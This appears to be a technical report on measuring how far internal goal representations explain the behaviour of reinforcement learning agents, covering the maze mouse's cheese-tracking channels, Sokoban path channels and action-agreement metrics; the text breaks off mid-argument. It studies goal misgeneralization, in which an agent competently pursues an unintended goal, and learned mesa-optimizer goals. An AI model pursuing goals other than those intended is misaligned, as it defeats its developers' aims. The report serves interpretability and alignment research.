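# Measuring how much of a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour its internal goal representations explain

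## The maze agent and the question of what explains its choices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many agents are neural networks. At each step, the network takes in an observation, such as an image of a game screen, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a large set of numbers from the previous layer's output, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. The agent's policy is the whole rule that maps situations to action probabilities.

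In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes a network during training but plays no part in its computations afterwards, and nobody writes a goal into the network. Trained agents still often behave as if they were pursuing a goal, and researchers have found activations that seem to represent it. This report is about measuring how much of an agent's behaviour those activations explain. Its running example is a small network that moves a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese.

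### The agent and its training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the maze agent for their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a game from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, so the agent meets many different mazes and cannot memorise a route. The agent controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

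The network has 3.5 million adjustable parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image and outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the image. The input is a colour picture of the whole maze, 64 pixels on a side, and the available actions are moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. The network has no memory and receives only the current frame, so its action probabilities depend only on that image. This makes it unusually easy to study, because a researcher can place the mouse on any free square and run the network once to get the policy's action probabilities there.

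Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen versions of this agent, one for each number *n* from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right *n* × *n* region of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the main source for what follows, mostly studies the version with *n* = 5. With *n* = 1 the cheese is always in the corner square, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn exactly the same reward in training, whereas with *n* = 5 their rewards can differ. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, pointed out in a comment on the team's earlier blog post of the same title (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) that a mouse that merely walks to the top-right region still has to find the cheese there. Training therefore gave this network a use for information about where the corner is and where the cheese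 is.

### Where the agent goes

Once the mouse is trained, researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse still moves competently, but it often passes the cheese and heads for the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or wanders.

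Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in a run. p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, averaged over the possible rewards. p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule from observation to action with no goal behind it, averaged over the possible rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on simulated trajectories in a simple grid. For a policy that walked to the old location of the goal, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, so the agent explanation fit much better. For one that moved at random until it hit a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was an agent was about 0.07. They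 concede that the definition is hard to use beyond toy cases, because it requires a sensible prior over goals and the computation soon becomes intractable. Researchers have mostly studied the maze agent by looking at where it goes.

The maze agent does not always go to the same place. Mini and colleagues ran the *n* = 5 agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between it and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice depends on distance, but not only on how far it has to walk. The blog post shows one maze where the agent makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese, and another, with the cheese farther from the corner, where it won't make a detour of two. In some mazes it ends up at neither target. The team first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided this was a mistake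 because the agent's goals were evidently richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the corner". The runs that missed the cheese can include such cases, so they did not necessarily end at the corner.

To study the choice itself one needs the place where it happens. Mini and colleagues call this the decision square, the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. Here is an invented maze of 7 × 7 squares, with walls marked #, the start S, the cheese C, the top-right corner T and the decision square D:

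```
. # . . . . T
. # . # . # #
. # . # . . .
. # . # # # .
. . D . . # .
. # # # . # #
S # . . . . C
```

From S, both routes go two squares up and two squares right, to D. The corner is eight steps from D, starting upwards, and the cheese is six steps from D, starting to the right. Procgen mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares, and a maze has at most one decision square. Some mazes have none. For example, if the cheese lay in the corridor just above D, it would be on the way to the corner, and watching the mouse reach the cheese would not show which of the two it was heading for.

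Suppose that at D the policy gives a probability of 0.55 to going right, 0.40 to going up and 0.05 to everything else. Going right, the most probable action, leads to the cheese, but the mouse will go up towards the corner on two visits in five. An account of the agent's goals can therefore predict the probabilities correctly and still get many individual choices wrong.

The alternative, counting how often the agent reaches each object, is a weaker measure because it mixes the agent's preferences with its ability to navigate. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with a related Procgen maze task. In a maze reduced to 5 × 5 squares, even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object within the limit of 500 steps per episode.

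### What later work found from the outside

Much of the research on goal misgeneralization since then has been about when it arises and how to train it away. Researchers first found that more varied training helps. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

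Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may or may not be enough. A level is distinguishing if an agent loses reward there by pursuing the wrong goal. In their version of the maze task, the cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels, and the distinguishing levels are those where it is elsewhere. Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that 1% of the mix is distinguishing, and that a mouse that ignores the cheese loses 0.8 of the attainable return on those levels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average loss is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well stop at this policy.

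Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best attainable return on a level and what the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where π is the policy, θ the level and V the expected return. Instead of a fixed mix, an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy's regret is greatest, and the policy trains to make that worst case small. Against the mouse that ignores the cheese, the adversary would pick distinguishing levels only, and the loss rises from 0.008 to 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the levels the adversary could choose from.

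That is the ideal case. In experiments on the cheese-in-the-corner task, standard training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, whereas every regret-based method tested generalized correctly at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The strongest combination generalized correctly in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it required computing the best attainable return exactly, which is rarely possible outside small mazes. When that return was estimated from samples, the same level-editing method did worse than standard training on a harder task with keys and chests.

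More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained maze agents on one goal object, or on two in succession, and then had them choose between pairs of objects, many of them new. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Shape tended to affect these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. I would not assume that such a preference holds in another set-up without testing it.

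All of this treats the network as a black box. A low regret score, for instance, shows that a policy earns nearly all the available reward, but not whether the network still contains a representation of the corner that could control the agent's behaviour in some level outside the training space.

### How the eleven channels came to light

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each, or 32,768 activations in total. The 16 × 16 grid covers a game grid of 25 × 25 squares, so one activation corresponds to a patch about a square and a half wide.

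The blog post describes an informal search. Turner had suggested comparing the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese. Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels that differed and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. He set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, which made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese and changed little else. The team then looked through the other channels while moving the cheese around, and settled on eleven "cheese-tracking channels" whose activations visibly followed it.

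Nobody set a numerical threshold for "follows the cheese", which affects how to interpret every later score for the eleven channels. People notice a bright spot that moves with the cheese, but they are much less likely to notice the same information spread over forty channels or stored as a pattern with no obvious shape, so the list could easily be incomplete. Moving the cheese also can't show which activations represent the corner, the other target, because the corner doesn't move within a given maze.

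Choosing the eleven channels by eye may also have favoured channels that happen to be influential. Mini and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and the blog post gives a little evidence for it. When the team replaced the values of channel 52, picked at random for comparison, the action probabilities changed less than when they replaced those of channel 55, wherever the replacement values came from. If the eleven are simply more influential than average, comparing them with eleven random channels will show a difference even if tracking the cheese has nothing to do with it. A better procedure would score all 128 channels on how often their peak falls on the cheese, set a cut-off using one set of mazes, and run the tests on another.

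### Predicting a choice, controlling it, and carrying all of it

Researchers have several ways to test a candidate feature like channel 55. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what the agent does without it. Resampling replaces the activations with those the network computed on a different input, such as a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Steering edits a feature to produce a particular behaviour, such as walking to a square the experimenter chooses.

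These tools bear on different claims, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the feature predicts the choice. A channel that marks the cheese will do this to some extent almost automatically, because the position of the cheese alone helps to predict where the mouse goes. The channel could predict the choice even if no later layer used it to select an action. That may be the case in the maze agent, whose convolutional layers feed both the policy and a "critic", which estimates future reward and is used only to guide training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues showed that the policy and the critic can diverge. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when they made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. A feature in the shared layers might therefore affect the critic's estimates but have hardly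 any effect on the actions.

A stronger claim is that the feature controls the agent's choice, so that changing the feature changes what the agent does. Testing this requires intervening on the feature by ablation, resampling or steering. Mini and colleagues got partial control of the mouse by editing the cheese-tracking channels. But such control may cover only a small part of the behaviour if other channels hold the same information or if the edit only changes decisions that were already close.

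The strongest claim is that the feature carries everything the choice depends on. This can be tested by keeping the feature fixed, changing everything else, and checking whether the choice stays the same. Different tests of the same feature can give different figures without contradiction. In an invented example with 100 decision squares, a probe on the feature might predict the agent's choice in 85, overwriting the feature might reverse the choice in 30, and keeping the feature while changing everything else might preserve it in 55.

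Taken literally, the strongest claim about the eleven channels is false. The mouse has to get round walls, and its choice at the decision square varies with the distance between the cheese and the corner. Because mazes differ in size, a marker of the cheese's position isn't enough to determine that distance. The narrower claim worth testing is that all the information the policy uses about the cheese's position passes through these channels, and that no other information about the maze does.

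## What an internal feature can stand for: a goal, a location, a plan or a move

A feature that predicts an agent's actions may represent a goal, a location, a plan or a move. A goal is what the agent is pursuing, such as the cheese rather than the corner. A location is where something is, whether or not the agent is pursuing it. A plan is the route the agent is going to take, and a move is its next action. A channel that marks the cheese's position therefore holds different information from one that marks what the mouse is pursuing, even if both help to predict the same step.

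The same feature can fit all four descriptions. When the mouse is at the decision square D in the 7 × 7 maze above, about to set off for the cheese, an active feature could accurately be labelled as a goal ("the cheese"), a location ("bottom right"), a plan ("right, right, down, down, right, right") or a move ("right"). Each label predicts the step to the right.

An experimenter can separate them by copying the feature's activations into another maze. In the maze below only the bottom two rows have changed. The cheese now lies a short way below D, and x marks the place where it used to be:

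```
. # . . . . T
. # . # . # #
. # . # . . .
. # . # # # .
. . D . . # .
. # . # # # .
S # . . C # x
```

Suppose the experimenter records the feature at D in the old maze and holds it at those values on every step in the new one, while the rest of the network processes the new maze normally. What the mouse does next depends on what the feature stands for:

| What the feature holds | What the mouse does from D |
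|---|---|
| A goal ("go for the cheese") | Goes down and reaches the cheese in 4 steps |
| A location ("the cheese is at the bottom right") | Goes up and all the way round to x, in 14 steps |
| A plan (the old route) | Takes two steps right, then pushes down against a wall |
| A move ("right") | Takes two steps right, then keeps pushing right against a wall |

The result for a location holds only if the mouse is pursuing cheese. If it is heading for the corner, it takes the same first six steps and then carries on to T, because the cheese's location doesn't affect a mouse that isn't pursuing cheese. Real results will also be less clear-cut than those in the table, because other channels may still hold the cheese's true position and a feature may mix several kinds of information.

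Language models allow a version of this test, since the same task calls for different text in different settings. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) say a goal must be in place before the action starts, be able to lead to different actions in different environments, and last while the action is under way. They had a model write programs in several steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They recorded the output of 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) just before the model began a step in Python, and inserted it while the model was processing an unfinished C++ program. The model then carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases, which could not have happened if the output had held only the next few words of Python.

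The result is a little weaker than it looks, because Sen Sharma and colleagues had selected those heads, on a simpler task, for output that transferred between programming languages, and because the language model that judged success gave credit for partial implementations. The "goal" here is also one step from a list in the prompt, so one could equally call it an item in a plan.

### Is channel 55 a motivation or a belief?

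Mini and colleagues presented channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader commenting on their blog post asked why they didn't take it simply to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that this belief is the obvious thing to change when somebody moves the cheese.

Grietzer's main reason was that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to trigger different computations. He suggested treating each channel as a gate to a computation for pursuing cheese under slightly different conditions. The post gives some evidence for this. Setting a single activation in channel 88 to a high value attracted the mouse much as the same edit in channel 55 did, but in channel 42 the edit worked only in certain parts of the maze. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, also suggested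 that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently.

Turner replied that changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is part of changing its motivation. He defined a cheese-seeking motivation as a subcircuit that locally attracts the agent to some part of the maze. This part moves with the cheese whenever cheese is present. He argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not motivational, so it shouldn't be surprising to find that one includes a channel that only encodes where the cheese is.

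The reader agreed but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, no dependable rule connects a change in its beliefs to a kind of behaviour such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that do allow such control, if it has any. Turner accepted this too, but he was more interested in how learned motivations are built than in finding a way to control agents.

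A maze where the mouse leaves visible cheese alone helps show how these positions differ. In one example from the post, the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and then walks to the top-right corner. Does channel 55 mark the cheese in such cases just as it does when the mouse goes for it?

For some mazes the architecture settles the matter. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, so by this depth the cheese's pixels can affect at most a patch of 10 × 10 activations out of 16 × 16. Turned round, this means that an activation at the cheese's position depends only on what lies within about eight squares of it. Now take two large mazes that are identical within that window but have different walls further off, so that the walk from the mouse to the cheese is short in one and long in the other. As long as the mouse stands outside the window, channel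 55 must have exactly the same value at the cheese in both. If the mouse goes for the cheese in the first maze and for the corner in the second, that value cannot represent the difference. (The argument doesn't cover the maze in the post, where the mouse passes well inside the window.)

The reader's description fits this pair of mazes easily, since the belief is the same and only the choice differs. Turner's fits as well, but only because his "motivation" is the whole subcircuit and channel 55 is one of its inputs. On his account, the cheese may attract the mouse in both mazes, but less strongly than the corner does in one of them. This could be tested by wiping the mark from channel 55 at the decision square of the second maze. Suppose the policy initially gives the step towards the cheese a probability of 0.30. If wiping the mark lowers that to 0.15, the cheese was attracting the mouse,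 but the corner attracted it more. If the probability stays at 0.30, channel 55 was contributing nothing in that maze, although it still marked the cheese. Grietzer's view predicts more specifically that wiping channel 42 will matter in some mazes where wiping channel 55 doesn't.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the name belongs to the channel or to the circuit that reads it. In the terms used here, the evidence favours calling channel 55 a location feature. The mouse follows when an experimenter moves the mark, but this is consistent with a location feature, because a false belief about where the cheese is would also send a cheese-seeking mouse to the wrong place. The "cheese vector", an edit that often makes the mouse behave as if the cheese weren't there, is consistent with it too.

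### Channels for going up and going right

If channel 55 holds a location, the network must choose between the cheese and the corner somewhere after that channel. In 2023 another researcher looked for this choice in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that produce the action probabilities. The researcher first compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across rotated versions of the pair and many random mazes, a high sum went with a cheese path that led up.

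This held reliably only when the cheese was in the top-right training region. The researcher then put the mouse on decision squares and kept the cases where the channel's sum exceeded 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the mouse almost always went up, which led to the cheese. The mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but that usually led to the corner.

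Channel 73 behaved the same way for "right". When its sum was above 30, the mouse's most probable step was to the right in 98% of mazes, whether or not the cheese was in the training region. When the cheese was in the training region, it lay to the right in 98% of these mazes. When it was outside the region, it lay to the right in only 33%, and in the other 67% moving right led towards the corner.

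So the channel kept the same relation to the action but was no longer reliably related to the cheese, which makes these move features. Somebody who had studied only training mazes could have labelled channel 73 "the way to the cheese" with excellent accuracy, but that goal account would fail as soon as the cheese moved. The percentages describe only the cases where the channel was strongly active, so they don't measure how well it predicts the mouse's steps in general.

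The researcher also checked that channel 121 affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the unmodified mouse found the cheese about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% when channel 121 was set to zero. Setting 16 of the channels that looked most important to zero together changed the policy considerably in the one maze shown, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This means that many other channels contribute to the same behaviour.

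The researcher hypothesised that many components each push for some direction, some along the path to the cheese and others along the path to the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. If this is right, the choice would result from the sum, and the network may contain no feature for "cheese rather than corner".

### Routes in Sokoban

The maze studies found features that represent locations and moves, but none that clearly represents a route. Researchers have found features that represent routes in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. Because the player can't pull a box, one careless push may make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps.

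Two groups studied agents with an architecture called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). These agents learn by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the game. Each agent has three convolutional layers with memory, and each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board. The agent runs through all three layers three times before every action.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never". Both labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they can be assigned only after the episode.

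Most squares are labelled "never", so accuracy is a poor measure. If 90% of squares had that label, a probe that always predicted "never" would be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a given label that are correct) with recall (the share of squares with that label that the probe identifies), and the macro version averages F1 over the five labels. The probe that always predicts "never" would score 0.95 for that label and zero for the four directions, an average of 0.19.

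On this measure, the probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board instead of the activations. This comparison matters because a probe might work out the route by itself. As a related precaution, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) requires the probe to output the whole plan at once, so that its early answers can't help it construct the later ones.

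When drawn on the board, the decoded arrows mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, and the probes' scores rose over the 15 extra passes through the network. The board did not change during those steps, so we would not expect the scores to rise if the feature only recorded where things were.

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, they built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations along the short way, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison they repeated the procedure with randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The figures are success rates in percent over 200 levels of each kind:

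| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes clearly do better than the random ones, but in five of the six comparisons, random vectors also sent the agent the long way in roughly three levels out of ten. Their success varied enormously from one random probe to the next. The 56.2% for the box's route in the first layer is therefore only about 25 percentage points higher than the rate for random vectors.

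Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that one can do without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC agent and found that many of them directly mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. They call these path channels. To test their labels, they edited the channels during 10,000 steps of play, trying each time to make the agent take a different action of their choosing. The grouping by kind of information in the second column is added here:

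| Channels | What they represent | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, boxes, agent | Location | 8 | – |
| Box movements | Plan | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | Plan | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | Plan | 29 | – |
| Next action, at the agent's square | Move | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the whole board | Move | 4 | 99.7% |
| No clear label | Unknown | 21 | – |

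The score for agent movements is low because those channels matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not filter for that. Edits based on probes scored 82.5% for box movements and only 20.7% for agent movements. They attribute this to the probes also picking up channels that merely correlate with the route. These rates aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who counted whole levels solved the long way rather than single actions.

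The channels also differ in how far ahead they predict. The next-action channels predict the next action almost perfectly but nothing after it. Short-term path channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones predict movements further ahead. If two boxes are to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

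A further test removed what the path channels had stored from previous steps, but let them recompute their values from the current board. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when the test was repeated on the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when it was repeated on the same number of randomly chosen path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how the network forms the routes. The first layers activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Sets of weights called plan-extension kernels spread this activation to the neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker kernels pass it to the channel for another direction, which lets a route turn. Walls produce negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along the route until a blocked path disappears. When two routes for the same box compete, the channels for different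 directions suppress each other and the stronger one remains. Four more agents trained from different random starts developed similar channels and kernels.

### Better predictions, less about the objective

In the Sokoban agent, edits to move channels changed the next action almost every time, and edits to the routes of boxes did so in about six cases out of seven. The table lists no group of goal channels. The agent's objective of putting boxes on targets shows up only in how it builds routes, because the kernels start a route at each target.

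An observer can learn almost nothing about an agent's objective from a move. They can learn more from a plan, because it has a destination, but different objectives can produce the same plan. A mouse looking for cheese and a mouse that likes the bottom right of the first maze would both take the same route there from D. To tell them apart, an observer has to collect plans from many mazes and see what their endpoints have in common, which is the same inference they would make from watching where the mouse goes. However, plans can be read before the agent acts, and they include routes it considered and dropped.

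Even a plan feature with a high score predicts the agent's actions only after the network has processed the situation and computed the plan. A correct account of the goal would predict them in a maze before anyone had run the network on it.

An agent's plans can give a wrong impression of what it prefers, as an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows. Their agent seems to favour whichever route connects first in its memory, rather than short routes as such, even though it usually pushes a box along the shortest route and training penalised it 0.1 for every step. The shorter route normally connects first because activation spreads one square at a time. The researchers gave the agent a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, and set its memory so that both were already drawn to within two squares of the target. The agent took the longer one. When they left a gap of three squares in the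 long route and two in the short one, it took the short one.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They treat the strength of activation along a route as a kind of learned value, which, unlike the training reward, doesn't account for the route's length. The evidence that this agent searches for routes is strong, but they inferred its goal from the kernels and from special cases like this one. They hope later work will identify a model's goal directly. They also list behaviour they can't yet explain, such as how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

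### What a goal representation has to keep

A formal definition from robotics makes the difference between acting well and representing a goal more precise. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies two-level agents that receive their goal as an input. The higher level proposes a nearby subgoal in compressed form, and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. This raises the question of how much information the compression can safely discard.

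Let S be the current state, G the goal, A the best action and Z the compressed goal, which the agent computes from S and G. The representation is action-sufficient if

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

where I is conditional mutual information, the amount that G still reveals about A to somebody who already knows S and Z. It is value-sufficient if

Δ_V = I(V; G | S, Z) = 0

where V is the value of the state for that goal, meaning the reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. Many existing methods train Z to predict V and assume that it will then also do for choosing actions.

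A feature that determines the value of a state may not determine the best action. Suppose an agent stands at an integer s on a number line, can step left or right, and loses one point per step until it reaches the goal g. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes later losses count for less, the value when the goal is three steps away on either side is −(1 − 0.9³)/(1 − 0.9) = −2.71. If Z is the distance |s − g|, it determines the value exactly, so Δ_V = 0. But if the goal is equally likely to be on either side, left and right are equally likely to be the correct step given Z, so Δ_A is one bit. If Z is the signed difference s − g, both gaps are zero.

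Hyeon and colleagues prove that this loss is irreparable. They measure how far a policy that depends only on S and Z falls short of the best policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The shortfall is the sum of a modelling error, which better training can reduce, and Δ_A, which no training of the policy can touch. For a value-sufficient representation they also derive

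Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action beyond what the value gives, and the second is how much of that information Z contains. On the number line, the first term is one bit, and the signed difference contains all of it while the distance contains none.

Their remedy is to train the representation together with the policy that acts on it. On simulated tasks from a benchmark called OGBench, in which an agent rearranges cubes and other objects, this raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.41 with three cubes and from 0.01 to 0.28 with four. When the agent had to work from images, the success rate on the cube task rose from 0.05 to 0.53. With two cubes, however, a simpler agent without subgoals reached 0.69, compared with this method's 0.42. Passing on the uncompressed subgoal gave only 0.23 with three cubes, apparently because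 the higher level then has too much irrelevant detail to predict.

Action sufficiency requires a representation to hold enough information to choose an action, whatever else it contains. In a small grid world where they could compute every quantity exactly, Hyeon and colleagues found that a representation did well when it kept only the directions of the required movements and not the distances. If every pair of state and goal has a single best action, a Z that encodes only that action is action-sufficient, because knowing the goal would add no information about which action to take. A feature that represents only a move can therefore score perfectly on this criterion even when the goal can't be recovered from it.

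The definition carries over to the maze agent if A is the step the policy takes, G the position of the cheese, S everything else in the image and Z the eleven cheese-tracking channels. A gap of zero would mean that, once we know S and the channels, knowing the cheese's position would not help us predict the mouse's next step. This is much weaker than the claim that the policy gets all its information about the cheese through these channels, because the gap is also zero whenever the cheese's exact position can be read off the channels, even if no later layer uses them.

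## Action agreement between a goal account and the policy

The most direct test of a goal account is to compare the actions it predicts with those the policy favours. Take N situations, such as N mazes with the mouse on the decision square. Let π(a | s) be the policy's probability for action a in situation s, and q(a | s) the probability that the account gives it. The top-action match is the share of situations in which both favour the same action:

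M = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax_a q(a | sᵢ) = argmax_a π(a | sᵢ)]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers who can only watch the agent have to use the action it took instead of the one it favours. Even a perfect account then gets some choices wrong, as at D in the first 7 × 7 maze, and the best score it can reach is called the noise ceiling.

Graded versions of action agreement compare the probabilities themselves. Total variation distance is the amount of probability one would have to move between actions to turn one distribution into the other:

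TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |q(a | s) − π(a | s)|

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-probability lost by predicting with q instead of π:

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / q(a | s)]

Without access to the policy's probabilities, one can use the average log-likelihood that an account assigns to the actions taken, (1/N) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ | sᵢ). Given enough data, this ranks accounts in the same order as the KL divergence, because it approaches the negative KL divergence minus the policy's entropy, which is the same for every account.

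At D the policy goes right (towards the cheese) with probability 0.55, goes up (towards the corner) with probability 0.40 and does something else with probability 0.05. Four invented accounts would score as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Account | Right | Up | Other | Top action | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Match | 0.45 | Infinite |
| Cheese, few mistakes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Match | 0.35 | 0.56 |
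| Cheese narrowly preferred | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Match | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Corner narrowly preferred | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No match | 0.10 | 0.02 |

All three cheese accounts match the policy's top action, but two of them give it far too much probability. The corner account has a different top action, yet it describes the policy much better than those two. Total variation is barely affected by errors about rare actions. If an account rules out an action the policy takes 1% of the time, the error may add only 0.01 to the total variation, but it makes the KL divergence infinite. The usual fix is to give every action a small minimum probability, though the score then depends on the minimum chosen.

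### From a goal to an action

"Get the cheese" doesn't predict any action by itself. It needs a theory of competence, which describes how well the agent turns its goal into actions. The simplest theory is that the agent always takes the shortest path, which in a Procgen maze gives exactly one step from each square. Noisy optimality allows for mistakes:

q(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

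Here Q(s, a) is the value, according to the goal under test, of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always picking the best action when β is large.

The choice of theory can matter as much as the choice of goal. Suppose the mouse values the cheese and the corner equally, the run ends when it reaches either, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. From D the cheese is six steps away, so going right is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Standing still wastes one step, so it is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The corner is eight steps away, so going up is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Turning back to the left is also worth 0.43, because the mouse can return and still reach the cheese in eight steps. Under noisy optimality, the mouse should therefore turn back exactly as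 often as it goes up, whatever β is. But the policy at D goes up 40% of the time and does everything else except going right only 5% of the time.

A different theory keeps both goals but has the mouse first pick one, the cheese with probability 0.58 or the corner with probability 0.42. The mouse then takes the correct step toward that goal 95% of the time and some third action otherwise. This theory predicts probabilities of 0.55 for right, 0.40 for up and 0.05 for the rest, which match the policy's.

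An account may also need to include beliefs. In a follow-up post on the maze agent's behaviour, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner considered a mouse that gains value on every turn for being near the top-right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and discounts the future, but doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. If it knew, the same goals could predict different actions, since reaching the cheese would cut off all later value from the corner. They doubted that models of this kind would hold up in detail.

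With so much freedom, more than one goal account will fit the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a policy can't be split uniquely into a planning algorithm and a reward function. Researchers should at least fix their theory of the agent's competence before they score an account. Otherwise, they can explain away any wrong prediction by adjusting that theory.

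### Forced moves inflate the score

Most of a mouse's steps reveal nothing about which goal it is pursuing. Suppose a researcher tests two accounts in 1,000 situations. In 900 of them only one move makes sense, such as going forward along a corridor, and both accounts predict it correctly. The other 100 are real choices between the cheese and the corner. An account based on distances gets 80 of these right, and "always cheese" gets 70 right. Their overall scores are:

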